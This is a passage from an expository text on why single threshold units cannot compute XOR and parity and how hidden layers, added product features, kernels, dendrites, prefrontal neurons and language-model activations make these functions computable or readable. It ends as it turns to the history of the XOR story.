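If a network computes XOR with two hidden threshold units and no direct connections from input to output, the hidden layer must map at least two inputs to the same corner of the square. If all four inputs went to different corners, each hidden unit would be on for exactly two inputs. The only threshold units on two bits that do this copy or negate a single bit. The hidden layer would then only rotate or reflect the square, and the output unit would still have to compute XOR or its complement, which a single threshold unit cannot do.

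The hidden units also have to be nonlinear. Suppose they passed on plain weighted sums, a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ and b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the output unit gave these the weights v₁ and v₂. Its total would be

(v₁a₁ + v₂b₁)x₁ + (v₁a₂ + v₂b₂)x₂,

which is just another weighted sum of the inputs. Constants added along the way only shift the threshold. A network with linear hidden units is therefore equivalent to a single threshold unit, however many units and layers it has. The midpoint proof gives the same answer, because a linear map sends midpoints to midpoints, so the two diagonals of the square still share a midpoint afterwards.

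A hidden layer can also compute XOR with units whose output changes continuously instead of jumping. A standard choice in modern networks is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its weighted sum when that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If s is the number of inputs that are on, ReLU(s) − 2 × ReLU(s − 1) equals 0, 1 and 0 for s = 0, 1 and 2, which is XOR.

### A smaller network with direct connections

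If the output unit also receives the inputs directly, one hidden unit is enough:

b₁ = [x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2],
y = [x₁ + x₂ − 2b₁ ≥ 1].

The output unit's sum is 0 when no inputs are on and 1 when only one is on. When both are on, the hidden unit fires and lowers the sum from 2 to 0. The hidden unit computes AND, which is the mask x₁x₂, so the sum is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, the normal form of XOR from the previous section.

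In this network, the four inputs stay distinct, and the hidden unit gives them a third coordinate, which is 1 for 11 and 0 for the others. A plane can then separate 01 and 10 from 00 and 11. Since a single threshold unit cannot compute XOR, a network of two units is the smallest possible.

### Parity with one hidden layer

Parity depends only on s, so a hidden layer can start by measuring s. Let hidden unit Gₖ test whether at least k inputs are on, for k = 1, 2, …, n, and let the output unit add the results with alternating signs:

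Gₖ = [s ≥ k],
y = [G₁ − G₂ + G₃ − … ± Gₙ ≥ 1].

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) includes a short proof that this network computes parity. When s inputs are on, exactly the first s hidden units fire, so the output unit computes 1 − 1 + 1 − … with s terms. The terms cancel in pairs, so the sum is 0 when s is even and 1 when s is odd. For four inputs, the values are as follows:

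| s | G₁ | G₂ | G₃ | G₄ | Alternating sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For two inputs, G₁ is OR, G₂ is AND, and the output is "OR but not AND". This is the three-unit XOR network in slightly different form. Fung and Li's *Minimal Feedforward Parity Networks Using Threshold Gates* (2001) showed that, for n up to four, the minimum number of hidden units for n-input parity is n if connections run only between neighbouring layers. The four-input network above therefore needs all its hidden units unless it is given connections that skip a layer.

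Connecting the inputs directly to the output unit halves the number of hidden units. Paturi and Saks (1990) describe this construction in *On Threshold Circuits for Parity* and credit it to Saburo Muroga's 1971 book on threshold logic. One hidden unit fires if at least 2 inputs are on, another if at least 4 are on, and so on for each even number up to n. If s inputs are on, the number of hidden units that fire is s/2, rounded down. The output unit receives s from the direct connections and subtracts 2 for each hidden unit that fires, which leaves the remainder when s is divided by 2. If five of seven inputs are on, for example, the units for 2 and 4 fire and the sum is 5 − 4 = 1. For n = 2, this is the XOR network with one hidden unit.

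In hardware, a signal sent over a direct connection can reach the output unit before the signals from the hidden layer. *Constant Depth Threshold Circuits For Exhaustive Epistasis Detection* (2026) describes a parity circuit for spiking chips, whose units communicate by brief pulses. The circuit's direct connections delay each pulse by one time step so that it arrives with the pulses from the hidden layer.

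### Parity from the binary digits of the count

With more layers, parity needs far fewer units. The last binary digit of s is 1 exactly when s is odd, so a network that writes s in binary has computed parity on the way. It can find the digits one at a time, starting with the largest. For four inputs, s has up to three binary digits:

b₂ = [s ≥ 4],
b₁ = [s − 4b₂ ≥ 2],
b₀ = [s − 4b₂ − 2b₁ ≥ 1].

Each unit receives all the inputs and the digits already found. It subtracts the value of those digits from the sum of the inputs and tests whether the remainder is large enough for the next digit to be 1.

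| s | b₂ | Rest | b₁ | Rest | b₀ (parity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For n inputs, the network needs one unit per binary digit of n, which is log₂(n + 1) rounded up. No weight is larger than n. For two inputs, the network has two units, one hidden and one output, and is again the XOR network with one hidden unit.

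*Solving parity-N problems with feedforward neural networks*, by Wilamowski, Hunter and Malinowski, lists matching sizes for the three designs. The single-layer design uses N hidden units, the design with direct connections uses N/2, and the cascade, where each unit feeds all later ones, uses between log₂(N + 1) − 1 and log₂(N + 1). The table below includes the output unit in each count. Depth is the number of units on the longest path from input to output.

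| Design | Units, 4 inputs | Depth, 4 inputs | Wires, 4 inputs | Units, 1,000 inputs | Depth, 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, alternating signs | 5 | 2 | 20 | 1,001 | 2 |
| One hidden layer, direct connections | 3 | 2 | 14 | 501 | 2 |
| Binary digits | 3 | 3 | 15 | 10 | 10 |

With four inputs, the binary-digit network saves no units compared with the network with direct connections, and it has one more layer. With 1,000 inputs, it needs only about a fiftieth as many units. But its ten units must run one after another, because each depends on all the earlier digits, while the hidden units in the other two designs can all run at once.

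### One hidden layer is enough for any Boolean function

Parity is convenient because it depends only on the number of bits that are on. For an arbitrary Boolean function, a hidden layer can have one unit for each input pattern on which the function is 1. The unit for a pattern with p bits on gives those bits weight 1 and the others weight −1, and it turns on when the weighted sum is at least p. Any missing or extra bit lowers the sum, so only the exact pattern reaches p. The output unit computes the OR of the hidden units.

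For XOR this gives the hidden units [x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1] and [x₂ − x₁ ≥ 1], which detect 10 and 01. Neither unit fires for 00 or 11, so this network maps both inputs to the same corner.

If a function is 1 on more than half the patterns, the network needs fewer hidden units if they detect the patterns on which the function is 0 and the output unit's decision is reversed. No function of n bits therefore needs more than 2ⁿ⁻¹ hidden units. The network is a lookup table that ignores any regularity in the function. For the parity of 20 bits it has 524,288 hidden units, whereas the alternating-sign design needs only 20. Using one hidden unit per pattern is also wasteful with ReLU units. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) gives a general recipe for the parity of k bits with a hidden unit for each of the 2ᵏ patterns, then shows that four units, half as many, are enough for k = 3.

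Most functions of n inputs have no regularity to exploit, and a counting argument shows that a network with one hidden layer of threshold units needs exponentially many of those units to compute them.

1. One threshold unit can compute at most 2^(n²) different functions of n bits (for n of at least 2), by the region count described earlier. The m hidden units together therefore allow at most 2^(mn²) combinations.
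2. Once the hidden units are fixed, the 2ⁿ inputs become at most 2ⁿ points in a space of m dimensions. The same region count gives the output unit at most 2 × (2ⁿ)ᵐ = 2^(mn + 1) ways to divide them.
3. The network can therefore compute at most 2^(m(n² + n) + 1) functions, whatever its weights.

There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ Boolean functions of n inputs, so m has to be at least (2ⁿ − 1)/(n² + n) for the network to compute them all. That is 2,497 hidden units for 20 inputs and more than 1.1 million for 30. Even a slightly smaller network can compute only a tiny fraction of the functions. With 20 inputs and 2,490 hidden units, it can compute at most one in 2²⁷⁷⁵. Like Minsky and Papert's counting argument, this one doesn't show that any particular function is hard.

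The universal approximation theorem is the continuous counterpart of the lookup table. George Cybenko proved it in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White separately. A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region to any desired accuracy, given enough hidden units with a smooth, S-shaped response. Later versions allow almost any response that is not a polynomial. Like the lookup table, the theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that a small one does.

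### A single unit with a different response

Both proofs that a single unit can't compute XOR assume that the unit outputs 1 whenever its sum is above the threshold. This response is monotone, meaning that increasing the sum never changes the output from 1 back to 0. XOR requires an output of 0 at s = 0, 1 at s = 1 and 0 at s = 2. A unit that outputs 1 only when its sum is between 0.5 and 1.5 computes XOR by itself, and it has the same two parallel boundary lines as the three-unit network.

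A unit with a wave-shaped response can also compute XOR. *Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection* (2026) compares two responses to the sum s = x₁ + x₂. A monotone curve gets three of the four XOR cases right, while sin(πs/2) gets all four because it is 0, 1 and 0 when s is 0, 1 and 2. In *Growing Cosine Unit* (2021), a single unit with the response z·cos(z) learned XOR exactly by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error.

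A single unit could compute the parity of any number of bits if its response alternated between 0 and 1 at successive whole numbers. But with equal weights on all inputs, each additional input requires one more reversal in the response, so this design replaces the hidden units of the other designs with a more complex response curve.

### Dendrites that respond less to stronger input

Real neurons need not be monotone either. They receive most of their input on dendrites, branching fibres that lead to the cell body, or soma. In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) recorded from dendrites in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from 27 epilepsy patients and three brain tumour patients. They injected current into a dendrite and measured the voltage there and at the soma.

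Above a threshold current, the dendrites produced calcium-dependent electrical spikes. These spikes were highest when the current just reached the threshold and shrank as it increased, unlike spikes at the soma, whose height barely changes with the current. On average, a current about 39% above the threshold reduced the height of the dendritic spikes to little more than a third of its maximum.

The effect sometimes affected the cell's output. Gidon and colleagues found that stronger dendritic current led to less firing in four of 12 cells whose repeated dendritic spikes could make the soma fire. In one cell, currents of 260 and 275 picoamperes made the soma fire, but weaker and stronger currents did not. In 20 of 37 cells, however, the dendritic spikes stayed in the dendrite and did not make the soma fire.

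These recordings varied the strength of one injected current. Gidon and colleagues tested the two inputs that XOR requires only in a computer model, built from a digital reconstruction of a neuron. They gave one section of the model's dendrite a response that imitated the recorded one, and attached two groups of 25 excitatory synapses (contacts through which other neurons drive the cell). Either group alone triggered a large dendritic spike, but both together triggered a much smaller one. Adding 20 inhibitory synapses restored the large spike because inhibition brought the total input back towards the level at which the response peaks. In their diagram of the whole cell, only the dendrite computes XOR, while the soma computes AND or OR.

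Computer models in which one branching neuron computes XOR go back at least to 1993. The new finding in 2020 was a response, recorded in human cells, that could support the computation. In *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, a commentary on the study, Fişek and Häusser (2020) wrote that the study's model showed XOR to be possible "in principle". They warned that patients' diseases, medication and age make human tissue samples hard to compare, and that finding out how an intact brain uses such dendrites would require recordings in living people. *Non-linear Neurons with Human-like Apical Dendrite Activations* (2020) describes an artificial unit with a response modelled on the recorded one, and a single such unit can learn XOR.

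Yoon (2024), in *Geometrical determinant of nonlinear synaptic integration in human cortical pyramidal neurons*, found no XOR-like response in recordings at the soma when the stimulated synapses were on the outermost dendrites. The study covered 172 cells from 22 patients and used laser pulses to release a neurotransmitter at up to 35 synapses on a branch almost simultaneously. The result counts against the idea that any strong combined input will silence a cell. However, the study did not directly repeat the 2020 experiment, which used a sustained current and measured the spikes in the dendrite itself.

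Timing may explain the difference. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, simulated human neurons with the dendritic mechanism from the 2020 model. When the synapses were active at irregular, unrelated times, either of two pathways alone made the soma fire, but both together held its voltage too high for it to fire. The full XOR pattern appeared in at least 18 of 20 runs under every condition they repeated. When all the synapses were active at the same moment, as they nearly were in Yoon's experiment, the pattern disappeared because the high voltage did not last.

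Li and colleagues built the dendritic mechanism into their simulation, so the simulation is not independent evidence for it. They write that the full response still needs direct validation in biological neurons. Reviews can sound more certain, as when Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026), in *Local processors*, describe the human dendritic spike as capable of implementing XOR within a single branch. The recorded response curve supports that capability, but the evidence that a cell fires for either of two synaptic inputs alone and stays silent when both are active still comes from simulations.

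## Can added input features replace the hidden layer?

For XOR, one added feature can replace the hidden layer. In the smallest XOR network of the previous section, the hidden unit only computes the product x₁x₂. A threshold unit that receives this product as an extra input can form the sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which is the normal form of XOR.

### What one product adds

If the inputs u₁ and u₂ take the values −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, their product alone is enough to compute XOR. The product is 1 when the inputs agree and −1 when they differ, so a unit computes XOR if it gives the product a weight of −1 and each input a weight of 0. Substituting u = 2x − 1 gives u₁u₂ = 1 − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂), so u₁u₂ and the 0/1 expression x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ differ only in scale and offset.

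The perceptron rule learns XOR in one pass when the product u₁u₂ is added as a feature. The features below are the constant 1, u₁, u₂ and u₁u₂, and the weights start at zero.

| Input x₁x₂ | Features | Target | Score | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (1, −1, −1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
| 01 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | +1 | 0 | (0, 0, 2, −2) |
| 10 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | +1 | 0 | (1, 1, 1, −3) |
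| 11 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (0, 0, 0, −4) |

The corrections cancel in the first three weights, just as they did without the product, but they add up in the fourth. The rule makes no mistakes on the second pass. Each feature vector has squared length 4 and the margin is 1, so the convergence theorem allows up to four corrections, and the rule makes all four.

Many other features would also work. Any function f of two bits has the form c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + cx₁x₂, where

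c = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0).

Statisticians call c the interaction. It is zero exactly when f is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs, and such a feature adds nothing the threshold unit couldn't already compute from the inputs. If c is not zero, the unit can recover the product by subtracting the linear part of f and dividing by c. OR therefore works as well as AND, and so does (x₁ + x₂)². But the unit needs a weight of −2/c on the feature, so a tiny interaction requires a huge weight, which magnifies any noise in the feature.

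### Cover's counting theorem

Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem, published in 1965, explains why a single extra feature is enough. It concerns N points and a threshold unit with d adjustable parameters, counting the threshold as one of them. The points must be in general position, which for two inputs means that no three of them lie on a line. The number of ways in which the unit can label the points is then

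L(N, d) = 2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d − 1)].

The proof adds one point at a time. Each labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some hyperplane that produces the labelling can pass through the new point. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through that point removes one free parameter, so L(N + 1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d − 1). The formula follows from this recurrence and the fact that a single point has two labellings. Cover and Efron trace the geometry to Jakob Steiner, who proved the theorem in two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Ludwig Schläfli, who extended it to any number of dimensions.

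With two weights and a threshold, the unit can produce only the 14 labellings of the four XOR points counted earlier. A third weight, for an added feature with a nonzero interaction, raises this to 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16, so the unit can compute every function of two bits. Moving the points within the plane does not make all 16 labellings possible. Some placements let a line separate the XOR classes, but they make some other function and its complement inseparable.

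The unit can produce every labelling when there are no more points than parameters, and exactly half of them when there are twice as many points as parameters. When the numbers are large, the fraction it can produce falls sharply around that two-to-one ratio. By the approximation in the lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a unit with 1,000 parameters can produce all but about one in a million labellings of 1,800 points, and only about one in 100,000 labellings of 2,200 points.

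The theorem also implies that a unit that can compute every function of n bits needs 2ⁿ parameters, one for each input pattern, whatever features it uses.

### How many products?

A polynomial threshold function tests whether a polynomial in the inputs is positive. Powers are unnecessary, since x² = x when x is 0 or 1, so the polynomial is a weighted sum of masks. Minsky and Papert called the polynomial's least possible degree the order. Most later authors call it the threshold degree, though *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC0* (2019) lists four more names, including "strong degree" and "sign degree".

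The number of products of at most D of n inputs, including the constant, is C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, D). For 20 inputs, this number grows with D as follows.

| Degree D | Products, 20 inputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 211 |
| 3 | 1,351 |
| 10 | 616,666 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |

Parity needs the last row of the table because its threshold degree is n. With 0/1 inputs, every mask on one or more inputs must have a nonzero weight. With inputs of −1 and +1, a single product of all n inputs gives the parity, so changing the encoding removes almost all the terms but leaves the degree at n. A designer who knows that the task is the parity of all the inputs can supply that one product. If only some of the inputs matter and nobody knows which, every subset of the inputs gives a different candidate product.

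Parity has the highest possible degree, n, but a typical function still needs a degree of about n/2. With 2ⁿ input patterns, Cover's formula implies that a unit needs about 2ⁿ⁻¹ parameters to produce half of all labellings, and getting that many parameters requires products of up to about n/2 inputs. By this argument, almost every function needs a degree of at least n/2, rounded down. It is harder to prove that a degree near n/2 is enough, because the corners of a cube are not in general position and the unit may therefore produce fewer labellings than the formula gives. Ryan O'Donnell and Rocco Servedio proved that n/2 plus a constant multiple of √(n ln n) is enough for almost every function.

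Anthony (2026), in *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree*, removed the extra term. For even n, almost every function has threshold degree exactly n/2, as James Aspnes, Richard Beigel, Merrick Furst and Steven Rudich conjectured in 1991. For odd n, the degree is nearly always one of the two whole numbers nearest n/2, though nobody has proved that the two are equally common.

The proof uses error-correcting codes. A codeword of a Reed–Muller code lists the values of a low-degree polynomial, in arithmetic modulo 2, at all 2ⁿ inputs. Each value is then erased with probability 1/2, and recovery fails if the remaining values don't determine the codeword. Anthony shows that the probability that a random function needs a degree above D is at most twice the probability that recovery fails for a particular Reed–Muller code. Anthony then shows that recovery almost never fails when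 D is n/2 rounded up.

### Higher-order networks

Several groups in the 1980s built networks whose units multiplied inputs before adding them. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland's research group described "sigma-pi" units, which compute weighted sums of products. C. Lee Giles and Tom Maxwell argued in 1987 that a designer should match the order of a network to the order of the problem. A second-order unit, which can multiply pairs of inputs, learns XOR with the ordinary single-layer learning rule and no hidden layer.

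Giles and Maxwell also used symmetry to reduce the number of weights. If the answer should not depend on where a figure lies, all products that differ only by a shift can share a weight, as in Minsky and Papert's group invariance theorem. The network then has fewer weights to learn, but it still has to compute the products. A picture of 100 by 100 squares has about 167 billion products of three different squares.

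### XOR with a kernel

Kernel methods avoid writing out the products. A support vector machine, in the form that Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik published in 1992, finds the separating hyperplane with the largest margin. It uses the feature vectors only through their inner products, which a function called a kernel computes directly from the original inputs.

For two inputs of −1 or +1, take the kernel K(u, v) = (1 + u·v)². Expanding the square gives

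1 + 2u₁v₁ + 2u₂v₂ + u₁²v₁² + u₂²v₂² + 2u₁u₂v₁v₂,

which is the inner product of two vectors of six features, (1, √2u₁, √2u₂, u₁², u₂², √2u₁u₂) and the same for v. The product u₁u₂ is among them.

The inner product u·v is 2 when u and v are the same input, 0 when they differ in one place and −2 when they are opposite. The kernel values are therefore 3² = 9, 1² = 1 and (−1)² = 1.

```
        00   01   10   11

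00       9    1    1    1
01       1    9    1    1
10       1    1    9    1
11       1    1    1    9
```

The machine assigns each example i a multiplier αᵢ, which must be at least 0. With targets yᵢ of +1 or −1, it maximises

Σ αᵢ − ½ Σ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼK(uᵢ, uⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs, on the condition that Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. The matrix treats all four examples alike, so we can try a single value α for all of them. The diagonal then contributes 4 × 9 = 36 to the double sum and the other entries contribute −4, which leaves 4α − 16α². This is largest at α = 1/8. With that value, every example has a score equal to its target, which confirms that equal multipliers are optimal.

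The score of a new input v is

⅛ Σ yᵢ(1 + uᵢ·v)².

Two of the targets are +1 and two are −1, so the constant and squared terms cancel. The linear terms also cancel, which leaves only the cross term and a score of −v₁v₂. The machine has learned the product rule without anyone specifying which of the six features mattered.

The machine needs all four examples to learn XOR. Suppose we leave out 11 and train on the other three. The multipliers become 1/6 for 00 and 1/12 for each of the other two, with a constant of 1/3 added to the score. The missing input has kernel value 1 with every training example, so their contributions cancel. Its score is therefore 1/3, and the machine wrongly predicts 1. Leaving out any other example also leads to a wrong prediction for the missing input, so although this kernel can represent XOR, training on three cases does not produce the correct answer for the fourth.

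For larger problems, the kernel (1 + u·v)ᴰ covers all products of up to D inputs without listing them as features, and computing it for n inputs takes only about n multiplications. The machine still has to compare each new input with stored examples, and it cannot represent the parity of n bits if D is less than n.

### How well can a lower degree do?

Minsky and Papert's theorem implies that a polynomial of degree below n gives the wrong sign for parity on at least one input, but it doesn't establish how many. Aspnes, Beigel and colleagues answered that question in *The Expressive Power of Voting Polynomials* (1994) with a method that works for any Boolean function and gives tight bounds for parity.

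If we multiply the value of a polynomial of degree below n by +1 at each input with odd parity and by −1 at each input with even parity, the results add up to 0 over all inputs. This is because every term in the polynomial leaves out at least one input bit, and flipping that bit reverses the parity sign without changing the term, so the contributions cancel in pairs. If the polynomial had the correct sign wherever it is nonzero, none of the results would be negative, so they could add up to 0 only if the polynomial were zero at every input.

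Suppose that a polynomial p of degree k has the wrong sign on a set S of inputs. If S contains fewer inputs than there are products of up to t input variables, some nonzero polynomial q of degree at most t is zero on all of S. The polynomial p × q² then has no wrong signs, because it is zero on S and q² is never negative. Its degree must be at least n, but is at most k + 2t. So whenever k + 2t is less than n, S contains at least C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, t) inputs.

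A polynomial in the number of active inputs can reach this bound when n − k is odd. Its k sign changes occur near n/2, where most inputs lie, and it does not follow parity at the extremes. For 101 bits, the best accuracy is about 58% at degree 2, 84% at degree 10 and 98% at degree 20. An approximation therefore needs a degree of only a few times √n, far below the 101 that exact parity requires. Aspnes and colleagues also used the bounds to give a new proof that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need exponential size to compute parity. They showed that such circuits of polynomial size cannot approximate parity even with one added majority gate.

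### The AND of two threshold units

A function of degree D is linearly separable once products of up to D inputs are available as features, so standard algorithms for learning a separating hyperplane can learn it in time polynomial in the number of products. Sherstov reviews the successes of this approach in *Optimal bounds for sign-representing the intersection of two halfspaces by polynomials* (2009). Adam Klivans and Servedio proved that an OR of polynomially many ANDs has degree at most about n^(1/3) log n, nearly matching the cube-root lower bound that Minsky and Papert had obtained from the one-in-a-box theorem. O'Donnell and Servedio showed that formulas of size s and small depth have degree not much above √s. Both bounds led to the fastest learning algorithms known at the time.

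Minsky and Papert's AND/OR theorem showed that no fixed polynomial degree is enough for the AND of two threshold units, but it left open whether the required degree grows quickly with n, the number of inputs. O'Donnell and Servedio raised the lower bound to about log n / log log n. Sherstov's *The intersection of two halfspaces has high threshold degree* (2009) raised it to a constant multiple of √n, and his next paper raised it to a constant multiple of n, the fastest growth possible.

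The proof uses ratios of polynomials. Let f and g be the outputs of the two units, with +1 for true and −1 for false. Then f + g − 1 is positive exactly when both are true. If ratios of polynomials approximate f and g with errors that add up to less than 1, we can substitute them for f and g without changing the sign. Multiplying by the denominators, which we may assume are positive, gives a polynomial with the same sign. Good approximations by low-degree ratios therefore give a low-degree polynomial for the AND. Sherstov had already proved the converse, up to constant factors, so the remaining step was to find a threshold unit that no low-degree ratio approximates well.

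Minsky and Papert's averaging argument does not apply here, because it requires inputs with equal weights, and some of these weights must be exponentially larger than others. Sherstov chose the weights at random and proved that they work with probability at least 1 − e^(−n/12). The AND of two such units also requires exponentially many products, so a few well-chosen high-degree products are not enough.

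A hidden layer can compute the same AND with only two units. For parity, by contrast, a single product of the −1/+1 inputs replaces about n/2 hidden units. Added products can therefore replace a hidden layer, but the number required ranges from very few to impractically many, depending on the function.

### Random features and the prefrontal cortex

The added features can be random. Of the 14 functions that a threshold unit can compute from two bits, the eight variants of AND and OR have a nonzero interaction, so adding units with random weights will soon produce one that makes XOR separable. Rosenblatt's association units, which had random connections, already worked this way.

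Neuroscientists have looked for something similar in the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and flexible behaviour. Many neurons there respond to mixtures of task variables, such as which object an animal saw and what it has to do next. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Rigotti, Barak and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember a sequence of two objects. They distinguished neurons whose responses are sums of separate effects from neurons whose response to one variable depends on another. A linear readout could not obtain XOR from any number of neurons of the first kind, because their responses contain no interaction between variables.

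Rigotti and colleagues found many neurons with interactions, diverse enough for a linear readout to classify the task conditions in a very large number of ways. When the monkeys made mistakes, the number of dimensions in the neural activity collapsed. This correlation suggests that the animals use the extra dimensions, but does not establish it.

Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, compared data from a two-cue task with models in which cells receive fixed random inputs. These models only partly explained the mixed selectivity. The match improved when connections changed according to a rule inspired by Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together.

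In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) used XOR itself as the task and recorded neural activity from the first session onwards. Two macaques saw a colour and then a shape. Blue followed by a square, or green followed by a diamond, led to a reward, and the other two combinations did not. The animals only had to keep their eyes fixed on the screen, but as they learned the rule, they broke off more and more of the trials that would bring no reward.

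At first, a linear decoder could decode colour, shape and their XOR from the activity of 376 neurons. By the last stage of training, colour and shape were harder to decode, but accuracy for XOR had not changed significantly. Average accuracy across all 35 ways of splitting the eight stimulus conditions into equal halves also fell. When the animals were given new stimuli under the same rule, the neural activity for old and new stimuli lined up along a common axis.

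Wójcik and colleagues interpret this as a shift from random mixing to a code that is selective for the rule. In their random-mixing model, a decoder that learns XOR from the blue trials performs at chance on the green ones, whereas in their rule-selective model it transfers perfectly. Random features thus make XOR decodable at the start, and learning produces a code that generalizes to new cases. The evidence comes from two animals. Because the electrodes moved between sessions, it concerns changes in the population, not in individual cells.

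### XORs inside language models

A similar question arose about language models. Researchers often test what a model represents with a linear probe, a threshold unit trained on the model's internal activations. If a probe can read features a and b, it can generally read "a and b" and "a or b" from the same two directions, but XOR requires another direction. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested that models would make XORs readable even without an obvious use for them. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, reported that he had run experiments to prove Shah wrong but found that Shah was right.

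Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, short statements about the locations of cities. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". Probes on the activations at the final full stop classified the XOR of these two properties almost perfectly. A probe that computed OR would have reached 75%. Probes could still detect the XOR after Marks shifted the activations so that no linear probe could detect "not" on its own.

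If this held for all features, probes in general would often fail on data unlike their training data. Suppose someone trains a probe for a on data in which b is always 0. On those data, a and a XOR b are the same, so the probe will rely on both directions. When b is 1, a XOR b is the opposite of a, and if the two directions are equally strong, their contributions cancel and accuracy drops to 50%. In practice, probes often transfer better than that. A probe for truth that Marks trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, though transfer from statements without "not" to statements with it was much worse.

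One reader of the post tried the XOR of the speaker's name and the sentiment of Amazon reviews in another model and got no more than 75% accuracy, which a probe could reach by computing OR instead. Others objected that the data set was small. The activations had 5,120 dimensions and the probes had about 2,400 training statements, so by Cover's theorem a probe could fit nearly any labelling of the training data. Accuracy on held-out statements is a better test, but some probes for other properties scored far below chance on it because the training and held-out statements were not independent. When Marks repeated the experiment on 10,000 different inputs, these scores far below chance disappeared.

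Marks shuffled the model's weights to test whether any large nonlinear network produces XORs by accident. Probes could still read the two properties, a and b, but they read the XOR no better than the 75% baseline. In a reader's simulation, random ReLU networks made XOR readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Another reader suggested that the XOR comes from interference. If the model computes a slightly differently when b is present, that difference is an interaction, which a probe can amplify. This fits Marks's observation that the XOR direction accounted for much less of the variation in the activations than the directions for a and b did. A weak XOR direction would also do less harm to a probe for a.

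Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found a concrete mechanism in a small network. Its 1,000 ReLU neurons received 100 inputs, of which three were on at a time, and it learned to make the AND of every pair available to a linear readout. Every neuron contributed to every output. For any two inputs, the neurons fell into four classes, depending on whether each input had a small positive weight or a larger negative one. Representative values, ignoring the other inputs, are:

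| Inputs | A (both positive) | B₁ (second negative) | B₂ (first negative) | C (both negative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 01 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combination 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) equals AND. The same neurons also give XOR, as 2A + 8B₁ + 8B₂ − 8C − 0.5, without further training of the hidden layer. A network that learns to compute one useful function of its features can therefore make XOR readable as a by-product. Reading XOR takes different weights from reading a single feature, and in the discussion of Marks's post, Newgas gave this as a reason why probes still tend to learn solutions that generalise. The evidence for this mechanism comes from a toy network with artificial inputs, so it remains a hypothesis about large models.

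The strongest version of the claim, that a model makes the XORs of all subsets of its features readable, is impossible for more than a few features. A reply to Marks's post uses a theorem by Jürgen Forster to show that reading every such XOR exactly takes about 2^(n/2) dimensions for n independent features. Under this bound, 5,120 dimensions allow at most 24 features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can hold exponentially more features than it has neurons in a form that later layers can easily read, but only if few features are active at once. XORs of all subsets violate that condition because exactly half of the XORs equal 1 whenever any feature is on.

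A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Marks counted any accurate probe as evidence of a linear representation, but acknowledged that the term normally implies more. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) defines the hypothesis in terms of features that networks use, and cites counterexamples to its strong form, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The probing results show that XOR can be decoded from the activations. Meeting the survey's definition would also require showing that the model uses XOR, by changing the activations along the XOR direction and observing a change in the output.

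## Why did XOR come to stand for the failure of early neural networks?

The familiar story about XOR seems implausible. It says that Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that neural networks cannot compute XOR, that funding agencies took the proof as a verdict on the whole field, and that research stopped until 1986, when backpropagation made it practical to train hidden layers. (Backpropagation works backwards from the error at the output to find how a small change in each weight would affect that error.) But a student who follows the proof can usually find a three-unit network for XOR within a few minutes. If the story were true, a whole profession would have missed that network for 17 years.

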